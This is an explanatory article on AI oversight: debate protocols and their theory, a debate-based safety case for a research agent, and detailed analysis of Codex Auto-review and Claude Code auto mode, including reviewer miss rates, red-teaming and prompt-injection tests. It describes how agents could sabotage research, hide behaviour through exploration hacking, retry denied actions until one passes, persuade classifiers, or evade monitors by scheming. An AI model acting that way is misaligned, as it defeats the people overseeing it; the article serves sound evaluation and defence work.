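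This approach also requires that the debaters predict human judgements very accurately, and that there be a complete argument that a person could check given enough time. For a pull request, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works. The 2023 paper also leaves open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some questions.

The protocol needs two models because the classical theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail once the computation can consult human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-model protocols for such computations.

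### Estimating where an argument is weak

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, lets Alice go back to splitting a claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the false one. It works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice chooses the part where she thinks Bob's estimate is furthest off and says whether it is too high or too low.
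4. They repeat the process on that part, down to a claim small enough for a person to judge.

Alice gains points when Bob's estimates are inconsistent between rounds and she correctly predicted the direction of the error. Only the last round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement, so each debate needs just one.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by at most one percentage point. Alice scores only by showing where Bob is wrong, so she gains almost nothing from the hidden flaw.

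Honest arguments that depend on every detail are at a disadvantage. Bob can assign a slightly low probability to each of many true claims, which makes the conclusion look doubtful even though no single estimate is far off. The theorem therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if Bob's probability for each part is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion must be off by at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

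If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because small doubts about each part can add up. Conclusions that rest on overlapping evidence are more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4.

With d levels of splitting, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, whatever Bob does. This requires her to know the answer to every part of her argument. If Alice is right on only a share s of questions, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to

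s/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a small number that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Being right more often therefore pays better. If Alice settles on her strategy first and Bob then finds his best response to it, her answers at equilibrium will be almost always correct. This second result needs the stability and knowledge conditions to hold on nearly all questions.

Bob's part of the guarantee does not depend on stability. If the only available argument is unstable, Alice loses even if she is honest, so the protocol rejects some true answers to avoid accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs tend to be unstable because a single bad step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a formal language and reserve this protocol for claims that rest on evidence.

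Although each debate needs only one human judgement, developers need roughly ρ^d debates before the rewards carry a useful signal. With five levels of splitting, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if ρ is 10. The theorem's bound on Bob's computation is much larger. It grows about eightfold with each extra part in a split, and with the square of 1/η. For ρ = 4, five levels and an error rate below 5%, (1/η)² alone is about 170 billion. This is an upper limit, and a trained model might do well with far less computation, so developers can't yet use the theorem to estimate how much a real training run would need.

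An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments have used a simpler game in which two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model picks one. This game has little or none of the repeated splitting that the theorems rely on. The usual comparison is with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, right or wrong.

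In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on stories from QuALITY, the reading test used in the sandwiching experiments. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. Debate made judgements more accurate, since the debaters could bring out passages the judge had not seen. The same year, Kenton and colleagues gave weak judges problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues concluded in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that the benefit had not carried over to settings where the judge can see nearly everything the debaters can.

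That result is discouraging for coding agents, because the user can usually open the same files as the agent but lacks the time or skill to judge them.

Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that a consultant may argue badly when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper therefore also compares debate with showing the judge only the answer, on tasks where researchers can check the answers. It reports that debate helped weak judges reward stronger models.

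Very weak judges may have trouble following an adversarial exchange. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative method, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself, while weak ones find a consensus easier to verify. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a consensus gives no protection if both models make the same mistake.

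*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both people and models on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expertise to assess. The researchers accounted for judges' prior beliefs to separate the effect of the debate from existing knowledge. Across five experiments with 507 participants, debate helped human judges correct themselves.

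The results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. Neither result is strong evidence, because the p-values were 0.044 and 0.068, and about two of the more than 40 experiments with models would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if debate had no effect.

The difference between people and models matters because most plans for training with debate use a model to stand in for the human judge. If debate helps people judge but doesn't help the model that imitates them, training will reward the wrong debater more often than the results with human judges suggest.

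### From a theorem to a deployed agent

A theorem about debate describes how two players behave at the equilibrium of a game. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute work out what else a developer would have to show before such a theorem applied to a real agent. They present this as a sketch of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

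The hypothetical agent does AI research in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours before sending back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. Prover-estimator debate is supposed to train it to give correct answers, and the argument that this makes it safe depends on four claims.

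**Training has reached near-optimal play.** A plateau in scores doesn't prove this, because the model may have avoided strategies that would have scored higher, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never try a good counterargument that it is disposed to hide from people, so training never reinforces that counterargument. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably already playing well. Buhl and colleagues consider it a major gap that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking robustly.

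**Near-optimal play leads to correct answers.** The debaters will learn to exploit any consistent bias in the judge. Developers could measure people's errors on mathematics problems with known answers, though the results might not apply to research questions. They would also have to show that the model standing in for the human judge has no consistent errors. Even a perfect judge could accept some false arguments. Alice might use the same term in different senses in two parts of an argument, so that each part is true but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only one part would not notice, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against this.

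**The agent does not change much in use.** New kinds of work may bring out behaviour that training did not cover, and a deceptive model might behave well only until deployment. In the sketch, training continues after deployment to address this. Every answer and action goes to a debate, and developers regularly update the model on the results. This limits how far the agent can drift between updates, but both the debates and the updates must continue for as long as the agent is in use.

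**Rare errors are tolerable if a disaster requires many of them.** The agent will still make some mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each is as harmful as it could be. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, or ten on average. If the errors are independent, there is a 97% chance of at least five bad actions in a run, but almost no chance of 50. The argument therefore works if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but fails if it takes five.

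The errors also have to be spread across runs, because an average of ten bad actions per run could mean 200 in one run out of 20 and none in the others. Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from coordinating between runs, but the agent could still concentrate its bad actions in one run without raising its average error rate. The sketch adds a separate check for the finished paper. The developers hold several debates about whether the paper is sound and use it only if it passes them all.

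Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a finished system, whereas in established safety-critical industries the safety case guides how engineers handle hazards throughout a system's life.

Even if completed, the sketch would cover only work in which a few mistakes cannot do serious harm. An agent with permission to delete a production database can cause a disaster with one action, and retraining it would not restore the data.

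## Codex Auto-review, a second agent that rules on risky actions

A check that runs before an action can prevent damage that later retraining would not undo. In April 2026, OpenAI added such a check, called Auto-review, to its coding agent, Codex. A second agent approves or refuses actions that would otherwise wait for the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and reports its test results.

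Before then, Codex users chose between two modes. In the default mode, Codex could read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands. It had no network access, and it needed the user's approval to go beyond these limits. Full Access mode removed the limits. Codex's training still inclined it to follow policy, but nothing on the user's computer enforced the policy.

The approval prompts interrupted people even for ordinary requests such as fetching google.com, and long jobs stalled when nobody was there to answer. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this friction made users less safe. Some switched to Full Access, while others approved commands they didn't understand or wrote standing rules that let whole classes of commands run outside the sandbox. Inside OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Because a Python program can delete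 or upload files, this rule alone removes most of the sandbox's protection.

### How a request reaches the reviewer

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a web shop's failing tests. Codex reads the code, edits files in the project folder and runs the tests. The sandbox allows all of this, so nobody reviews it.

Codex then needs a library from the internet. The sandbox blocks the download, and Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, the software sends this request to the reviewing agent. It also sends requests to edit a file outside the permitted folders or open a new website in Codex's browser. The one exception listed in OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, is a request for approval to operate an app through the screen, which still goes to the user.

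The reviewer receives the exact request and a shortened record of the conversation, which includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only checks, but rarely does. It then weighs the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the harm the action could do.

Under the default policy, the reviewer should refuse to let Codex send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for passwords, weaken security broadly or permanently, or destroy data that may be impossible to recover. A company can replace part of this policy with its own rules, which take precedence over an individual user's. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. For example, deleting a folder may be acceptable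 if the user asked for exactly that, but not if Codex is only trying to free up disk space.

If the reviewer approves the download, it runs. Suppose Codex next asks to delete a cache folder that other projects also use. The reviewer refuses and gives its reason. Codex also receives a standard instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. It must either find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. For example, it might clear only the project's own cache, which is inside the sandbox. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

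The user can approve a denied action, but only for one retry of that exact action. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users make that exception.

Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn. About 1% of requests are denied, so an ordinary run would almost never reach three in a row by chance, and the rule mainly stops agents that keep trying after being denied.

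The cutoff after repeated denials also limits how many chances an agent has to find a request that gets through. If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests and judged each one independently, an agent that kept trying would have a 27% chance of getting one approved before its third denial. An agent that mixed in harmless requests could avoid three denials in a row and make at least ten attempts, raising its chance to 65% or more. The true chances could be much lower, because the reviewer will probably judge similar requests alike rather than independently. OpenAI also monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

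### Why the worker does not judge its own requests

OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run. Using a separate model call for that decision also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve, because researchers can give the reviewer stored requests and count its verdicts without running any coding jobs.

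Like OpenAI's code reviewer, the Auto-review agent may share blind spots with the model it checks. It is itself a Codex agent, and the version that Trębacz and colleagues describe ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, at a low reasoning setting. The two agents also read some of the same tool output, so a hidden instruction that misleads the working agent may also mislead the reviewer. OpenAI found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, so its choice of reviewer presumably gives up some accuracy for speed or lower cost.

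### Ten thousand actions and three interruptions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

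In manual mode, the last three groups would have interrupted the user 720 times. With Auto-review there were three interruptions, a 240-fold reduction that OpenAI describes as roughly 200-fold. Most of the reduction comes from the approvals, which cut possible interruptions from 720 to seven, a factor of about 103. Codex's ability to find another route cuts them from seven to three, a further factor of 2.3.

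With so few interruptions, the ratio is unstable. It would have been 180 with one more interruption and 360 with one fewer. The ratio also depends on the kind of work and how the user has configured the sandbox.

The sandbox handles about 93% of the actions without a model judging them. When too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends having the sandbox handle more of them. A user can add a specific folder that Codex may edit, or allow a precise command such as "cargo test", which runs a project's tests. Broad rules such as the one for "python" also reduce the number of reviews, but only by removing the boundary that the reviewer is there to guard.

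The snapshot doesn't show whether these were the right three decisions to put to the user. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer caught 90% of harmful requests, it would have let through about 0.8 harmful actions on average. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the denials were correct, or whether anyone checked the 713 approvals.

### Approval rates and catch rates

OpenAI tested convenience on real requests and safety mainly on artificial ones, because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer catches.

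| Measure | Source of the cases | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Requests approved | Real requests to leave the sandbox, from internal use | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions denied | Synthetic cases | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections denied, three categories | Synthetic cases | 99.3% |
| Prompt injections denied, all categories | Synthetic cases | 90.2% |
| Runs in which the reviewer would deny at least one action | MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% |

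The 99.1% figure measures how often the reviewer approved requests that users had approved in March 2026, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Users' approval is also an imperfect standard, since OpenAI argues for Auto-review partly on the grounds that users approve commands they don't understand. OpenAI gives a second approval rate, 99.93%, which counts every action inside the sandbox as approved (9,280 plus 713 out of 10,000 in the snapshot). This rate is an even weaker measure of safety, because the reviewer never saw most of those actions.

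By the end of April, Auto-review mode accounted for most of the tokens that Codex's desktop app used inside OpenAI. This is good evidence that staff find it convenient.

An overeager action is an agent's attempt to help the user that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as turning off a security check to make a program run. The reviewer let through 9.7% of the synthetic cases, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker, so it can happen in ordinary coding jobs.

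The headline catch rate of 99.3% for prompt injection covers attacks that try to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including the remaining categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, lowers the catch rate to 90.2% and raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. If the added categories made up two fifths of all cases, for example, the reviewer would have caught only about 77% of the attacks in those categories.

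Trębacz and colleagues explain in a footnote that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. That is plausible, since a test may label the deletion of a temporary file as an attack. But the researchers may have disagreed in other cases. OpenAI also wants Auto-review to block instructions from untrusted content that conflict with the user's, and the user might have refused even a small deletion that an outsider ordered. The 90.2% figure is safer to use for prompt injection in general, and the 99.3% figure for the three kinds of attack it covers.

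On MonitoringBench, OpenAI counted a trajectory (the whole sequence of steps in a run) as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even a harmless one. Suppose a trajectory contains 50 harmless actions, and the reviewer wrongly denies each with a probability of 0.9%, its rate on requests that users had approved. It would then deny at least one of them about 36% of the time, even if it never noticed the harmful action. A denial could also come after the damage. The 96.1% catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the reviewer stops a harmful action in time.

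OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these safety tests, so readers can't work out the margins of error. It also doesn't report how often the reviewer refuses actions that look dangerous but are harmless. Such actions would be a harder test of its judgement than everyday traffic, where almost every request deserves approval.

### What the boundary guarantees

A sandbox that works as specified confines commands to the permitted folders, whatever the agent intends. But it cannot distinguish a useful download from a theft of passwords, so it blocks both. The reviewer can often distinguish them, but in OpenAI's tests, people and AI systems acting as attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are working on fixes but don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

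OpenAI describes Auto-review as a change of reviewer that grants no new permissions. That is true of the settings, because the feature doesn't add editable folders or turn on network access. But once the reviewer approves a command, the sandbox no longer guarantees that the command stays within the original limits. In the snapshot, the sandbox confined 9,280 actions, while the safety of the other 713 that ran depended on the reviewer's judgement, as it would have depended on a person's judgement in manual mode.

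Many harmful actions don't require Codex to leave the sandbox, so the reviewer isn't asked to rule on them. For example, Codex could delete a day's work in the project folder or write a subtle fault into the shop's payment code. The faulty code could do damage weeks later, when the shop's owner runs it on a live server.

OpenAI also warns against relying on Auto-review to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. A scheming model could work within the sandbox or make its requests look innocent, and the reviewer has no access to the private reasoning that might reveal the plan. Trębacz and colleagues call for other monitoring to cover these risks, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

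### Changes to the reviewer

OpenAI's published figures describe the reviewer as it stood in April 2026. Vaughan reports in *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (2026) that on 16 April OpenAI replaced the fixed model name "gpt-5.4" in the reviewer's code with "codex-auto-review". OpenAI can now change the model behind that name without users updating their software, and a different model may have different error rates.

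The rules for when the reviewer runs have changed too. It used to examine every action that reached the approval stage, but *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test versions from 2 September in which this depends on Codex's mode.

Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects OpenAI's announcements, lists further changes in November. One reserves space in the reviewer's input for the results of selected commands, and another lets some reviews reuse the reviewer's earlier history. Both changes could give the reviewer more context, but the notes contain no new test results.

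The 5 November notes also mention documentation for command rules that require fresh human approval. A team could use such a rule so that a person decides on every command that deletes a production database.

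## Claude Code auto mode, a classifier in place of permission prompts

Codex Auto-review approves or denies only requests that the sandbox or approval settings would otherwise send to the user. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, but by default it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block a proposed action.

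Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team plan customers, in March 2026 according to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note extending the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week, although the published test results apply only to Claude Code.

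### Which actions reach the classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of permission checks. Suppose a user asks Claude to tidy up a project before a release. Claude begins by searching and reading files, which the first tier allows because the tools for this can't change anything. The first tier also applies the user's own permission rules, so a command the user has set to always allow, such as "npm test", runs at once.

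Claude then edits some source files. The second tier allows edits inside the project folder because the user can inspect them later with version control, which records every change. Finally, Claude proposes to delete old branches (separate lines of work) from the team's server. This falls into the third tier, which sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

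When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends permission rules that would let arbitrary code skip the classifier, such as a rule allowing every "python" command. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of such rules will always be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that a narrow rule can still allow a command with a destructive option to run unreviewed. A user can prevent this by sending nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

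The tiers determine only who approves an action, so a user who also wants to limit what a command can access once it runs has to turn on the sandbox.

### A fixed template and an editable policy

The classifier's instructions have a fixed part, which Anthropic writes, and lists that users can edit. The fixed part explains how to work out what an action would do. For example, if Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. It should also treat a chain of commands as a single action.

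The fixed part also explains how to tell what the user has authorised. Anything Claude decides on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. The request to tidy up the project doesn't authorise deleting branches from the server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

Users write the editable lists in ordinary prose. One describes the environment, meaning the code repositories, web domains and storage that the classifier should trust. By default it trusts only the current project and the servers already linked to it. According to Anthropic, the others work in this order:

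1. Hard-deny rules always block. The built-in one covers sending private data to outside destinations.
2. Soft-deny rules block destructive actions such as a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project.
3. Allow rules make exceptions to the soft-deny rules.
4. A specific request from the user overrides any soft-deny rule that still applies. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not.

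An organisation can't rely on these lists for an absolute ban. A developer can add an allow rule that overrides the organisation's soft-deny rule, and even a hard-deny rule works only if the classifier detects that it applies. An absolute ban requires a permission rule, which ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs.

A user can also set a limit in conversation by telling Claude, for example, not to push code. The classifier then blocks pushes, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation at every check. Anthropic notes in its guide to permission modes that the limit is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Permission rules persist, but they match the text of a command, so a rule that asks for approval of anything beginning "git push" misses a push written with an extra option between the two words.

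### Why the classifier doesn't read Claude's explanations

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but removes Claude's prose and the results of its tools. Removing the prose stops Claude from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, an agent trying to delete a server might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, and a model reading that claim could accept it.

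Removing tool results keeps prompt injections away from the classifier. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website for "validation", and Claude tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, only Claude's attempt to send passwords to an outside address that the user didn't mention, which is reason enough to block it.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the user says "cancel my job" and Claude tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't distinguish a name Claude found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up. Codex Auto-review could check, because it reads relevant tool results.

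Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others. Including Claude's prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record gives Claude's framing more influence over the classifier. Leaving out the user's messages as well as the prose and tool results gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

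Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts without relying on the agent to supply them. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and passes the result to the classifier. It also looks up whether the destination of a push is public or private. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open how much context a monitor should see, since more context helps it judge an action but also costs more and gives prompt injections another way to reach it.

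### Checks on incoming text and on subagents

Claude itself has to read files and web pages, so a separate probe scans them first. If one appears to contain an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and keep to the user's request. To succeed, an attack must get Claude to act despite any warning, and the action must look safe and authorised to a classifier that doesn't receive the malicious text.

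Claude can hand part of a job to a subagent, which is another copy of a model. The subagent receives Claude's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so a task Claude invented looks like one the user requested. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the user said.

The classifier also reviews each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the whole record, in case something the subagent read led it to act against the user. If this last review finds a problem, Claude still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top. Claude can therefore still use a report that was wrongly flagged, but it may also act on a bad one despite the warning.

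### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude, like Codex, gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. If the classifier returns no usable verdict, the action doesn't run.

At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless reviewed actions, so false alarms rarely bring an ordinary session to the total limit. The limit of three is a weaker barrier to a persistent agent than Codex's identical limit. Such an agent has a 43% chance of getting a dangerous action through before the third block, assuming the 17% miss rate from the test described below and, again, that attempts are independent.

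In the original design, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic has changed this so that, if such a run has no other way to request approval, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action but Claude keeps working. This prevents a false alarm from ending an overnight job, but it also removes the cap on the number of attempts Claude can make in these unattended runs.

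### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers yes or no in a single token and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second runs only on the rest.

Anthropic tested the original version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

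| | False alarms, real traffic | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data theft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, so we can calculate the share it releases. The first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions (100 − 6.6), and 83% (100 − 17) remained blocked after the second. The second stage therefore released 10.4 of every 93.4 flagged, or about 11%. The same calculation gives 4% for the synthetic data theft. Among harmless actions, the second stage released 8.1 of every 8.5 flagged, or about 95%.

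Suppose the classifier reviews 10,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. The first stage alone would stop about 19 of the harmful actions, along with 848 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about 17 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the second stage's reasoning therefore lets about two more harmful actions run but removes about 808 false alarms, any of which could have halted or diverted the work.

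Whether that trade is good depends on how much damage those two actions could do. A company could reasonably prefer the first stage alone for commands that touch a production database, because a miss could destroy the data, while a false alarm delays work by a few minutes.

The 17% has a wide margin of error because it comes from so few cases. The first-stage figure of 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so it presumably averages several runs. The cases may also be unrepresentative, because people had noticed every one of them. Overeager actions that nobody noticed could be harder or easier to catch.

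False alarms alone could produce the denial rate that Vorwerck (2026) cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, included a denial. If a typical session sends 26 harmless actions to the classifier, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would be enough to produce a denial in about 10% of sessions. To show that the denials were useful, someone would have to check how many were correct.

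### Mistaking a hint of consent for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

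A stage that reasons can do worse on dangerous actions than one that doesn't, because the reasoning that lets the classifier approve harmless actions that look dangerous sometimes also leads it to approve dangerous ones for poor reasons. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

Under the current, stricter rules, telling Claude "you can force-push" no longer clears a block. The user has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite, and an approval normally covers one action. These rules address the main cause of the misses, but the results Anthropic published in August don't include a new miss rate on real overeager actions, so it isn't clear how much the rules helped.

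Stricter rules also require more work from the user, and someone who leaves an agent running overnight can't name every branch in advance. Apollo Research likewise asks how a monitor can get informed consent for jobs that last hours or days without interrupting them.

### How well people review permission prompts

Anthropic concedes in its account of the original design that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The argument for making it the default depends on the claim that few people review actions that carefully. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to that account, and 97% according to the August article.

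A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions were probably harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests people review plans more carefully than single commands, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed every command for a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

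To measure how well manual review works, Anthropic used a research firm to hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did no harm if approved. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed.

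Testers also did worse as they saw more prompts, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Some of the decline may also have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, and the people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

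The 13.6% is hard to apply to ordinary work because the setting was artificial. The testers weren't using their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been destroyed, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether catching one makes a person more alert to the next.

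The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch. A command swapped in from outside has no connection to the conversation, whereas a real overeager action usually follows from something the user asked for. The classifier can mistake that kind of hint for consent, and it caught 83% of real overeager actions in the earlier test. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that did better in it, and the article reports no false-alarm rate for either side. Still, the gap of about 75 percentage points is too large for any one of these doubts to explain easily.

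Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or higher, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had a lower rate at every severity level tested.

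These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, and ten in each mode caused serious harm. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the harm was equal. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or how many took place.

Users also chose their own mode. Some return to manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in manual sessions however well users review actions. The comparison is consistent with the tester study, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

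### Red-teaming by Apollo Research

Apollo Research, a UK AI safety organisation, spent two weeks looking for harmful actions that auto mode would miss. It inserted synthetic failures and attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and advice on how to stop them. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public.

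Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The result on unseen attacks is good evidence that the changes did more than block particular examples. The drop from 12% to 7% is slightly weaker evidence, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report false alarms for this test, so neither result shows whether the changes increased them. Anthropic also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate in real traffic, since Apollo built the attacks to find weak points.

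### Prompt injection tests by Trajectory Labs

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection. The testers prepared 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 for each model |
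| Recent Claude models, checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

The test can't establish that auto mode stops injections better than Auto-review does, because the Claude models themselves resisted almost every attack with the checks off. If the average success rate of 0.09% covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most two attacks left to stop. On the Codex side, turning on Auto-review reduced the successes from about 137 to 42 of 720, a fall of 69%. The test therefore provides more evidence of Auto-review's contribution than of auto mode's, even though Codex did worse overall.

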